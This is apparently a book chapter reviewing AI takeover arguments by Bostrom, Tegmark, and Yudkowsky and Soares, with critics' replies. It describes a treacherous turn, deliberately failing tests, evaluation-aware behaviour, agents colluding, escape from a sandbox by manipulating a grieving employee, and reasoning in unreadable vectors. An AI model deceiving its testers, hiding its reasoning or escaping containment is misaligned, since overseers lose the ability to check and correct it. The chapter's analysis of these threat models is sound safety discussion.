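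MIRI replied to Davis that an AI wouldn't have to be omnipotent, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many things humans can't do. It also thought that the animal comparisons understated the possible gap, because electronic hardware could in principle run a million times faster than a brain. Davis had said that "all that running faster does is to save you time", and that a slower machine could do the same work if its owner waited. MIRI thought that saving time was what made the machine dangerous, because a group of AI scientists whose only advantage was speed could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

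These figures measure only thinking, and scientists do much else. A virologist who thought a million times faster could plan a century of experiments within an hour, but the cells in the dish would divide no faster. MIRI conceded in a note that if a breakthrough required a new particle accelerator, the time and materials needed to build it might limit the AI more than its speed of thought, and people would find the AI easier to monitor. Neither side showed how much of a takeover an AI could accomplish by thought alone. The answer probably differs from one superpower to another, since hacking and persuasion need far less equipment than new weapons do.

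### Paperclips and badly chosen goals

What an AI would do with a decisive strategic advantage depends on its goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine with the deliberately mundane goal of making paperclips becomes superintelligent without ever developing human values, and turns everything into paperclips. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* retells the example and notes that any mundane product would work equally well. Bostrom had used the example before the book, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he also expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every field of science.

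Bostrom argues that choosing a better goal may not solve the problem, because a superintelligence might satisfy the goal in a way its makers would hate. He calls this perverse instantiation. Nicholas Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) quotes two of Bostrom's examples. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into constant beaming smiles, and one with the goal of making them happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. This is much the same as Russell's King Midas problem, and the AI may know that nobody wanted the result.

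A second way for a goal to go wrong is infrastructure profusion, in which the AI turns everything it can reach into equipment for pursuing the goal. Davis summarises two of the book's examples. In one, an AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers still unproved in 2014, and takes over first the Earth and then the galaxy to build more computers. In the other, an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips makes them, then uses up the resources of the universe checking its count.

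The second case follows from the AI's goal, even though it looks silly. Suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that it has made a million paperclips, and one more check would make it 99.99 per cent sure. Nothing in its goal counts against checking, so it keeps checking for ever smaller gains in certainty. Its designers could penalise it for using resources, but they would have to set the penalty correctly for situations they hadn't foreseen. The problem is worst for a machine that maximises a single score, like Omohundro's chess robot, and matters less the less a real system resembles such a machine.

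Davis thought that teaching an AI ordinary human ethics would be one of the easier problems in the field. An AI with a superpower for manipulating people would need to understand what they consider moral, and he saw no great technical difficulty in getting it to follow a morality it understood. He proposed choosing some admirable people who had already died, so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He thought this would not make the AI a saint but would stop it from exterminating or enslaving anybody.

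MIRI answered, in line with the orthogonality thesis, that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral. Timing was also a problem. Engineers installing Davis's rule before the AI was intelligent would have to define "disapprove" in code and might get it wrong. If they waited until the AI could interpret the rule for them, they would need some other reason to trust its interpretation.

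Davis has since turned out to be right about the understanding, since AI systems now learn concepts such as disapproval from human writing and nobody has to define them in code. In NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware*, Bostrom says that in a conversation about moral philosophy these systems "will do better than many philosophers". He adds that they might still not be motivated to do what they conclude is right, which was MIRI's worry.

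Davis also recommended putting an off switch inside the machine, where the machine couldn't interfere with it. The switch would cut the power or set off a small grenade. This might work well on a robot, but it would do little to stop software that had already copied itself onto other people's computers.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that careful testing might not reveal a dangerous AI before its release, because the AI could behave well while it is weak and turn on its makers once it is strong enough to succeed. He calls this the treacherous turn. Even an unfriendly AI would have good reason to act friendly in a sealed test environment if it wanted to be let out.

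An extract from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, shows how this could happen to sensible people. AI spreads into transport, industry and armies, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a military drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI, so engineers build more intelligent systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude from years of real data that smarter AI is safer.

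Then some researchers test a seed AI in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment, and it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. Objectors face a long record of false alarms, a clear statistical trend and a large industry. The researchers let the AI out, and catastrophe follows. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

An AI planning a treacherous turn might accept being shut down if it expected the engineers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they drew the wrong lesson and trusted the next system more. It could also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

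The turn can also happen without any deceit at the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to give helpful answers, show a delightful personality and earn money. Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The early test results are accurate, but the researchers cannot use them to predict what the AI will do when it has more options.

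Danaher, a law lecturer at Galway, compared Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, and conclude that a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists answer that people understand too little to tell whether such suffering really is pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that seeming safe in tests doesn't show that an AI is safe, because a superintelligence may be pursuing a longer-term plan than people can understand.

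Danaher objected that no amount of good behaviour would then count as evidence of safety. He asked whether Google's self-driving car or Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, might already be hiding its intelligence and biding its time. He saw two possible conclusions. The idea of a treacherous turn may be absurd and need revising, because engineers have relied on testing with reasonable success. Or Bostrom may be right, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and should shut down all existing AI research. Danaher did not choose between them, but he gave a reason to take the second seriously. People see an AI only in artificial tests, whereas believers can look for evidence of God in the whole of creation.

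A passed test is evidence of safety to the extent that a safe AI is more likely to pass it than a dangerous one. Suppose engineers start out thinking that an AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe one would pass any given test 99 per cent of the time. If a dangerous one could pass by faking only 60 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent, ten passes in a row would reduce the chance that the AI is dangerous to under 1 per cent. But if a dangerous one could pass 99 per cent of the time, the chance would stay at 50 per cent however many tests the AI passed.

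So Danaher's criticism holds only for an AI that is already superb at deception. Good behaviour was excellent evidence about Watson, which couldn't have plotted anything, but it becomes weaker evidence as AI systems get better at recognising tests. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as evidence from an AI's internal workings. Bostrom doubted that this would be enough, since a sufficiently intelligent AI would suspect surveillance and adjust its thinking. He did allow that there might be a brief moment between an AI first thinking of deceiving people and hiding that thought.

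Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, thought that engineers would have much longer than a moment. He accepted that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to kill everyone, but he denied Bostrom had shown that progress in AI was likely to produce one. Agar compared the unsolved problem of controlling a superintelligence to that of building an electric car that could go 600 kilometres on one charge. The best in 2015 managed 435, but everybody knew roughly where the improvement would come from. He contrasted both problems with capturing a live Tyrannosaurus by time travel, which nobody has any idea how to do.

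He expected the way AI develops to solve the problem. Machines can know a great deal and still be bad at getting things done. Watson could answer "Christchurch" to a question about New Zealand's cities, but it couldn't plan a trip there. The first AI systems with aims of their own would therefore be clumsy, and people would notice their bad intentions. If a computer studying the causes of cancer formed the goal of giving people cancer, it might suddenly start telling those nearby to smoke and use sunbeds. Its programmers would then correct it, as parents correct a child. Later, many AI systems at different levels would keep one another in check.

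This is a good argument against a treacherous turn that comes without warning. Deception is a skill, and an AI's first attempts at it will probably be poor. But Agar assumed that programmers could "rewrite any offending lines of code". The behaviour of a modern AI system comes from billions of numbers learned in training, so there is usually no offending line to find. If engineers train a system not to behave badly, it may lose the bad aim or learn to hide it.

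The evidence so far fits part of Agar's account and part of Bostrom's. In the NDTV interview, Bostrom says that AI systems can often tell whether they are being tested. Researchers can see them reason about this in their chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, and some systems decide to behave differently for strategic reasons. As Agar expected, the early attempts are clumsy enough for people to notice. But these systems already plan around tests, which makes good results less reassuring.

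Agar's hope that AI systems would restrain one another has less support. Bostrom also described a group of OpenAI's agents that discovered during a hacking incident that they could communicate. Some urged others to give up their high scores to benefit the group, and many agreed.

### Bostrom's later views

In 2014 Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and Agar read him as calling for a delay until researchers had solved the control problem. Bostrom was still warning about AI in 2019, when he called it a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, as Al-Sibai (2025) recalls in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. In his next book on AI, *Deep Utopia* (2024), he instead asked what people would live for if AI had solved all their practical problems. Oxford closed his institute the same year.

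Bostrom hasn't withdrawn the earlier argument. In Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he calls the difficulties researchers now have with alignment "an unfortunate vindication". But he has become more hopeful about the takeoff. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he told the Swiss news site Watson that events had gone better in some ways than people might have feared. AI systems have improved year by year, which has left much more time to prepare than a sudden breakthrough would have. They also talk in natural language and understand human concepts. He still considers the risk substantial and says alignment is far from solved.

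The bigger change is in how he weighs that risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure the diseases, including ageing, that kill most of them.

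His simplest model supposes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

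Because life expectancy is an average, it can rise from 40 years to 56 at a 96 per cent risk of extinction, even though everybody would almost certainly die. In Bostrom's fuller models, launching at such odds is not the best choice if waiting would make AI safer. An immediate launch is usually best when the initial risk is low, and a delay, typically of less than ten years, is usually best when it is higher. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. If the risk is extremely high and safety research makes little or no progress, the best course in the model is never to launch.

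These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes a *Wired* interview in which Bostrom, who now calls himself a "fretful optimist", reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, saying "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". His interviewer, Steven Levy, pointed out that if AI kills everyone, no more people will be born. Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned about that, but the paper dealt with a different question. If 10⁵⁸ future lives are at stake, as his own earlier figures suggest, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify a very long delay.

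In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI development and called that position "abhorrent". When Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, he warned readers that it left out important factors. He had planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but the text was already very long, so he put it off for future work that "might never get done".

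## Life 3.0 (2017): the Omega Team and Prometheus

In Bostrom's takeover, an AI prepares in secret and then strikes. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* opens with a 19-page story that is nearly all secret preparation, carried out by the AI's owners. Tegmark teaches at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. The book's title refers to the third of three stages of life. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, can change its body and behaviour only by evolving. People are Life 2.0 because they can learn new behaviour, such as a language, but can't redesign their bodies. Life 3.0 could redesign both its body and its behaviour.

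Tegmark (2017) calls the story "The Tale of the Omega Team". The magazine Nautilus also published most of it as an excerpt, *The Last Invention of Man* (2017).

### From Friday morning to the first million

The Omegas are a small research team inside a technology company. Their colleagues think of them as likeable dreamers who are decades away from AGI, and the Omegas encourage this. They have concentrated on making their AI, Prometheus, skilled at programming AI systems, so it is far behind people in many other areas, such as social skills. They have read Good and want to start an intelligence explosion. Tegmark quotes Good's famous sentence in full, including the proviso about a docile machine. The Omegas know their plan is dangerous, but they think somebody less idealistic will do it if they don't. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project for the same reason.

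The Omega Team starts Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, having told their families that they are on a company retreat. Prometheus is slightly worse than they are at programming AI, but so fast that it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to finish an energy drink. By ten o'clock it has completed version 2.0, which is still below human level. Version 5.0, at two in the afternoon, astonishes them. By nightfall they have version 10.0 and put it to work earning money.

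The Omegas' first source of income is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, such as transcribing a recording or describing a web page. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of jobs there acceptably well. It writes a small program for each kind, and the Omegas run the programs on computers rented from Amazon, under thousands of false names they registered months earlier. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on rent. Customers usually pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas then spend the money on more computers.

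Money that doubles every eight hours grows about 9 per cent an hour and eightfold in a day. Tegmark compares this with the 9 per cent a year that might please a normal investor. He doesn't say how much the Omegas started with, but it needn't have been much. Eightfold growth yields a profit of seven times the starting sum, so to make $1 million on Sunday they would need about $143,000 on Saturday night and only $18,000 on Friday night. They stop expanding at about $1 million a day because they are running out of jobs and don't want to attract attention.

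The profit margin lasts only while customers pay human wages for work that a machine can do at less than half the price, and therefore only while nobody else has such a machine.

The Omegas also consider the stock market, where the AI in *Transcendence* made its fortune, but new regulations have limited what they could earn there. Computer games look more profitable, because they expect Prometheus to make a hit in a day with $1 million of computing and to earn $250 million from it in a week. Their money would double eight times in eight days, growing by about 3 per cent an hour. A security specialist on the team talks them out of releasing games, because players would be running Prometheus's code on their own computers.

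### Pandora's Box

The Omegas don't know how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they rely on boxing. The main system runs in a locked room with no internet connection. It learns from a stored copy of much of the web and can only send messages and documents to one computer that the Omegas control.

The MTurk programs are harder to confine, since they run on Amazon's machines. The Omegas put each one inside a virtual machine nicknamed Pandora's Box, which imitates a separate computer with no keyboard, monitor, loudspeakers or internet connection. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out. The box then erases its entire memory and reinstalls the program, so nothing carries over to the next job. The Omegas can't sell games this way, because a game needs full access to the player's hardware.

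Tegmark overstates the security of Pandora's Box when he writes that software can no more get out of it than people can travel faster than light. The Omegas wrote this virtual machine themselves and could have made mistakes, and programmers have found flaws in real virtual machines that let software out. Wiping the memory is a good second precaution, since it prevents a program from searching for a flaw over many jobs.

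A bigger weakness is the Omegas' choice of what to let out. They look for products they can easily understand, and decide that text and films carry no risk of a breakout. This may be true of a film as a computer file, but the outputs they thought harmless are the most powerful things Prometheus makes. The Omegas go on to use its films, news and advice to change how most of the world votes.

### From cartoons to world government

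By Sunday Prometheus can watch a two-hour film in about a minute, and after a few hundred films it predicts reviews well. That night the Omegas watch the first film it has made, an animated comedy in the style of *Frozen*, and some of them tear up at the end. Their streaming site opens the following Friday. The first episode of each series is free and the rest cost 49 cents each. The Omegas claim to buy their programmes from small producers in places such as Yakutsk, where few journalists will go to check. The site takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months. At 49 cents an episode, the later figure would mean about 200 million sales a day.

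Daily income grows from $1 million to $10 million in roughly the first month, doubling about every nine days, and then takes another two months to grow tenfold again, doubling about every 18 days. This is extremely fast for a company but slow for Prometheus, which doubled the Omegas' money every eight hours on MTurk. Once the Omegas have to win over customers and hire staff, their growth is limited by how quickly people act.

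Prometheus also finds ways to improve its hardware. The Omegas won't give it a robotic factory because they fear it would break out, so they hire scientists in several places and send them its research reports, pretending that colleagues at the other sites wrote them. Within two years the Omegas secretly have much better computers than anybody else. The public sees a technology boom. New companies sell a battery that stores twice the energy in half the mass and wire that superconducts at room temperature, and one tests a drug that makes the immune system attack common cancers. Over the following years robots take most of the jobs in farming, factories, shops and transport. The Omegas secretly own all these companies, which spend a good part of their profits on community projects and often hire the people they have put out of work.

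Within a year of the launch, the Omegas start free news channels, which carry no advertising and do excellent local reporting. Divided countries get one channel for each side. After about two years of earning trust, the Omegas begin using the channels to persuade viewers. Much of what they promote sounds admirable, such as nuclear disarmament and sympathy for old enemies. Support grows for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. The Omegas' hidden aim is to weaken every existing centre of power, and Prometheus chooses the candidates who win elections on this programme.

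In Tegmark's story, voters go along with the Omegas because the team can cheaply raise their incomes. The poorest half of the world had earned only about 4 per cent of global income, so doubling their incomes takes only about another 4 per cent. The Omega companies fund a Humanitarian Alliance, which gradually takes over the work of governments and eventually has a larger budget than all of them combined. Coups or uprisings remove the few dictators who refuse to be bought. The story ends with the Omegas in charge of the planet, without revealing what they plan to do with it.

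### When the owners take over

Barrat's and Ord's takeover scenarios depend on an AI escaping, whereas Prometheus stays in its box and its obedience lets the Omegas take over. Research on misalignment might prevent the Busy Child's catastrophe, but if it succeeded, it would give a team like the Omegas the obedient AI they need. An AI that refused to help its owners bribe and deceive people would be safer in this respect, though owners who wanted such help would have a reason to train it not to refuse.

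The Omegas' leader chose them partly for their commitment to helping humanity, and most people in the story are better off. But voters don't know who really governs them, so they can't vote the Omegas out. Chapter 4 includes a darker version in which, according to SuperSummary, the team uses Prometheus to set up a police state. The two versions differ in what the owners want, though the technology and the route to power could be the same.

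Tegmark also considers what would happen if several groups each controlled a superintelligence. He thinks this situation might not last, since a group that believed its AI was the most powerful would be tempted to strike first. Rivalry could therefore prevent a quiet takeover by one company but make war more likely.

In another version, from chapter 4, Prometheus breaks free. Impett writes in *Prometheus Wired*, a review for *New Left Review*, that Tegmark insists it would do so sooner or later. Tegmark explains why with an analogy. Suppose a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five, and a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. You could try to explain to them what to do, but that would be painfully slow, and you could do far more good outside.

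Barrat's prisoner among the mice simply wants to get out, but Tegmark's prisoner has the same aim as the guards. Tegmark's analogy therefore suggests that even an AI with a good goal might escape. It persuades largely because readers are confident that an adult knows better than a five-year-old what people need. The children can't check this, and the Omegas couldn't check whether Prometheus knew better than they did. Not every well-meaning prisoner would break out, either. A machine built on Russell's plan would be unsure what people want, so it would have some reason to stay and keep asking them.

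Tegmark also describes how the escape might happen, which Barrat never did. Johnson (2026), in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, mentions a scene in which Prometheus escapes by simulating an employee's dead wife. Cutting the internet cable would not prevent this, because Prometheus manipulates the grieving employee through the messages it is supposed to send.

Prometheus might also stop pursuing the goals its makers intended. Omohundro expected an intelligent machine to protect its goal, but Tegmark thinks its goal might change as it learns. He compares it to a four-year-old who expects to build a huge gingerbread house when she grows up. People outgrow such wishes, but a person is a poor model for a machine that maximises a single score. The Omegas face a risk either way, since Prometheus may not stay safe if its goals change, and any mistake in those goals is permanent if they don't.

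### Twelve endings

Chapter 5 describes twelve possible outcomes over the next 10,000 years. Conn (2017) summarised them for Tegmark's institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. The table shortens those summaries and adds whether each outcome is a catastrophe, which here means that humanity dies out or plainly loses its freedom for good.

| Outcome | What happens | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and superintelligences coexist under property rights | No |
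| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Arguable |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads share everything and have a guaranteed income | No |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents any other superintelligence, and technology stops advancing | Arguable |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier and lets them feel in control | Arguable |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Depends on its owners |
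| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | Yes, extinction |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | Yes, extinction |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals | Yes |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain AI research for good | Yes |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological life, like the Amish | Arguable |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means before building superintelligence | Yes, extinction |

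The Omega story is an example of Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario and could turn out well or terribly. Two of the five clear catastrophes, the "1984" and "self-destruction" scenarios, happen without a superintelligence, so Tegmark isn't suggesting that people would be safe if they never built one.

Some of the twelve outcomes are hard to tell apart. Innovation Vista, a consultancy's blog, counts the zookeeper outcome among those in which a friendly AI coexists with people, although the people in it lament their fate. Tegmark writes that the conquerors and descendants outcomes are remarkably similar, differing only in how the last human generations are treated. In the descendants outcome, those generations might die content, believing that the machines shared their values, but they couldn't be sure the machines weren't pretending. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) found serious drawbacks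 in all twelve outcomes, even assuming people will be able to choose among them.

### Hours or years

Robin Hanson, who had already criticised Bostrom's fast takeoff, made a similar case against Tegmark's in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought that such a rapid rise, on modest hardware and with little data about the tasks involved, required a single, simple, undiscovered design for general intelligence. He countered that people mostly learn particular skills, and that students struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. He added that technology has mostly advanced gradually, with the leading team only a little ahead.

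Tegmark concedes that progress in AI had looked fairly steady to him, and that both the fast takeoff and the single winner are controversial. But he replies that nobody knows enough to rule out a fast takeoff. He also argues that people can't rely on learning from accidents once a single accident could be devastating, which is why society spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than on the safety of mousetraps. Hanson answered that excessive caution had arguably killed nuclear power. He also pointed out that showing how a team could stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to improve its AI is little evidence that any team will find one.

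Events since 2017 have favoured Hanson on speed and Tegmark on generality. One AI system can now write a contract, a computer program and a film review, so a general method for many skills did exist. But companies needed years and huge amounts of data and computing to make it work. Unlike the Omega Team, they made their progress in public and have rivals. Johnson, looking back in May 2026, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google trying to outdo one another, and China threatening the American lead.

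Several of Prometheus's early feats were ordinary by 2026. Anyone could buy software that transcribed recordings, sorted images, described web pages or dubbed a speaker with matching lip movements, and AI systems routinely wrote code, including code for building other AI systems. Johnson says at the end of his review that he writes his own first drafts and then uses AI to improve them. These abilities didn't produce a secret fortune on MTurk, because several companies sell them openly and competition lowers the price of the work.

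The later parts of the story remained fiction. No AI had redesigned itself from below human level to superintelligence in a weekend, robots had not replaced most manual workers, and no company had taken over the work of the world's governments. Companies had dropped the Omegas' main precaution by selling AI agents that browsed the web and ran programs on customers' computers, and some agents had got out of test environments.

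The news channels are somewhere in between. In 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work on AI and algorithmic news selection* (2022), Tegmark said that propaganda was as old as civilisation but that machine learning could now scale it up enough to shape society. He had spent part of the pandemic on a project that used machine learning to help readers spot bias in the news, more or less the reverse of what the Omegas do. Existing technology can spread propaganda widely, but the story also requires one owner to become the most trusted source of news nearly everywhere, which is much harder.

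### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the book. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, found the warning persuasive and wrote that the vivid opening could have come from a screenplay. Keating was less keen on the flattering treatment of Elon Musk and the frequent plugs for Tegmark's institute. Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017) judged the book much more grounded than Tegmark's previous one, about multiple universes, and welcomed its attention to nearer-term problems, such as whether a defendant could get a proper explanation from a robot judge.

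A *Daily Telegraph* review, republished as TimesLIVE's *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017), praised Tegmark's modesty and clear definitions. But it doubted that more work in philosophy would produce a set of values to give a machine, since people have been fighting and arguing over values for thousands of years. This is a serious problem for the Omegas too, because they have to decide what is good for everyone without anyone having agreed to let them.

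Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, called the book "lucid and engaging" but complained that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his futures, which makes the exercise seem divorced from reality. Tegmark wants readers to decide which future they prefer and invited them to vote on a website. He counted the first 14,866 responses in *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017). Rose found the invitation noble but a little naive, and noted that much of the site promoted the book. The complaint has some force, because a vote can show which futures people would like but not which are likely or how to reach them.

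Impett was the most hostile, objecting that Tegmark says more about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and that he ignores the practical difficulty of building a superintelligence. Impett also wrote that many researchers would doubt whether a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, as Prometheus does. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but AI systems have since learned a great deal from text alone, so this part of the story is now easier to believe.

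## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025): the story of Sable

Tegmark asked readers to choose among twelve futures, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe only the one in their title. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the institute that had defended Bostrom against Davis, and Soares is its president. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier recalls that Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence himself. He soon came to see the idea as a danger.

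Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally. They expect everyone on Earth to die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99 per cent. Ord's estimate for an AI catastrophe this century was 10 per cent.

### The argument

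Yudkowsky and Soares write that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the process. Engineers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns a question into an answer. After each answer, an automatic procedure called gradient descent changes every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. After billions of repetitions the answers become intelligent, but nobody can look at the weights and tell why. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't read its character in its DNA.

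Yudkowsky and Soares's warning differs from Bostrom's. His paperclip machine is dangerous because it pursues exactly the goal its makers gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can't yet give a machine any goal that precisely. Engineers can only reward good behaviour, and the machine may behave well for reasons they didn't intend.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a machine grown this way would still behave as though it had goals. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that guards its queen, sets traps and wins. Whatever goes on inside it, Stockfish behaves as though it wanted to win, because such behaviour wins games. When engineers train a mind to succeed, the book concludes, "it is being trained to want" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The book also describes a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into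 computers and retrieve files. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, but the model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task.

Persisting at an assigned task is quite different from having aims of one's own. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complained that the book never establishes that a capable AI must want things. The republished review adds a note about an Anthropic experiment that might be a first sign of such wants. Models grading transcripts gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, and 3 per cent of the time when told that a good grade would. The models seem to have cared what happened to the author, which is a kind of want, though a benevolent one.

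The last part of the argument is that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the machine would win. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish either, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human player. They call the outcome an "easy call" and the details "hard calls". The chess comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because Stockfish has beaten people in many games with equal pieces and fixed rules, while there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

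In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper accepted this part of the book but preferred her own comparison. Her young children can't deceive her because they don't know what gives them away, such as superglue all over a five-year-old's hands. She thinks human plans for tricking a superintelligence would work about as well as her children's attempts to trick her.

### Evolution and dog breeding

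The book's best-known evidence that training doesn't determine what a mind wants is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, but it gave people hunger, lust, a sweet tooth and a concern for status rather than a wish to spread their genes. In the conditions of the time, those desires led to children. Once people could change their conditions, they invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener that supplies no energy.

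An imaginary inspector who visited people 50,000 years ago would have seen them go for honey and the ripest fruit and wrongly concluded that they wanted calories. No test available at the time could have shown that they wanted sweetness, because nobody could yet make something sweet without calories.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the lesson to Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users talking. Alexander retells their four versions of what a superintelligent Mink might do. In the simplest, it keeps people in cages and forces them to chat with it in tones of delight. If it prefers artificial partners, it kills the people and builds some. It might prefer strings of nonsense, such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp", to any conversation, much as some people prefer opioids to ordinary pleasures. Or it might prefer its partners angry, for no reason anybody could have guessed. The caged people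 are a case of Russell's King Midas problem. In the other versions, wording the wish perfectly would not have helped Mink's makers.

The main reply is that nobody was in charge of evolution. Kraus points out that no engineer could pause it, check how the animals were turning out, set them clever tests and change course. The philosopher William MacAskill added that developers can train a system away from any general desire to gain power or copy itself, whereas evolution strongly rewarded such desires.

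*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on an online forum, compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders decide which animals have puppies, much as engineers decide which answers earn a reward. Dogs have lower levels of a stress hormone than wolves, they release the bonding hormone oxytocin in response to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might still get rid of people and fill the world with ideal owners who would play with them more.

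*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the book's online supplement, discusses such differences and argues that an important one makes matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is too little for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Natural selection therefore produced people who looked like good friends in a simpler way, by producing people who were good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly, so it has room for a huge number of friendly patterns of speech without any friendship behind them.

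The essay on dogs draws a hopeful conclusion from the same fact. A genome has no room for a concept as complicated as human welfare, but AI systems learn the concept from text, and training can then tie it to their behavior. Some models, for example, will gently question a distressed user's delusions. Others have flattered such users, which the essay blames on companies that reward models for pleasing people. Both sides may be describing the same systems, in which case they disagree about whether engineers can distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that only appears to, before it is powerful enough for the difference to matter.

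Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a modest version of the analogy in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025). He argued that evolution shows the link between what training rewards and what a mind ends up wanting is complicated by default. Engineers can patch each fault they notice, but the patches tend to be shallow. His example was safety measures that fail as soon as users switch to Portuguese. This is a sensible use of the comparison, and the imaginary inspector's mistake shows how such a fault could escape notice. But it doesn't show how often engineers who are looking for these faults will miss them, and the book's claim that everyone would die depends on that.

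### One night on 200,000 processors

The story fills three chapters in the middle of the book. A company named Galvanic has trained a new AI, Sable, which has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in vectors of 16,384 numbers instead of words. Sable also performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law.

The book's supplement gives the example of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, which can perform only about 500 operations in a row for each word or piece of a word it produces. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and continue from there. People can read these notes when they are in words. Vectors, which are lists of numbers, might hold more than a word does at each step, but people couldn't read them. Researchers call this kind of private language neuralese.

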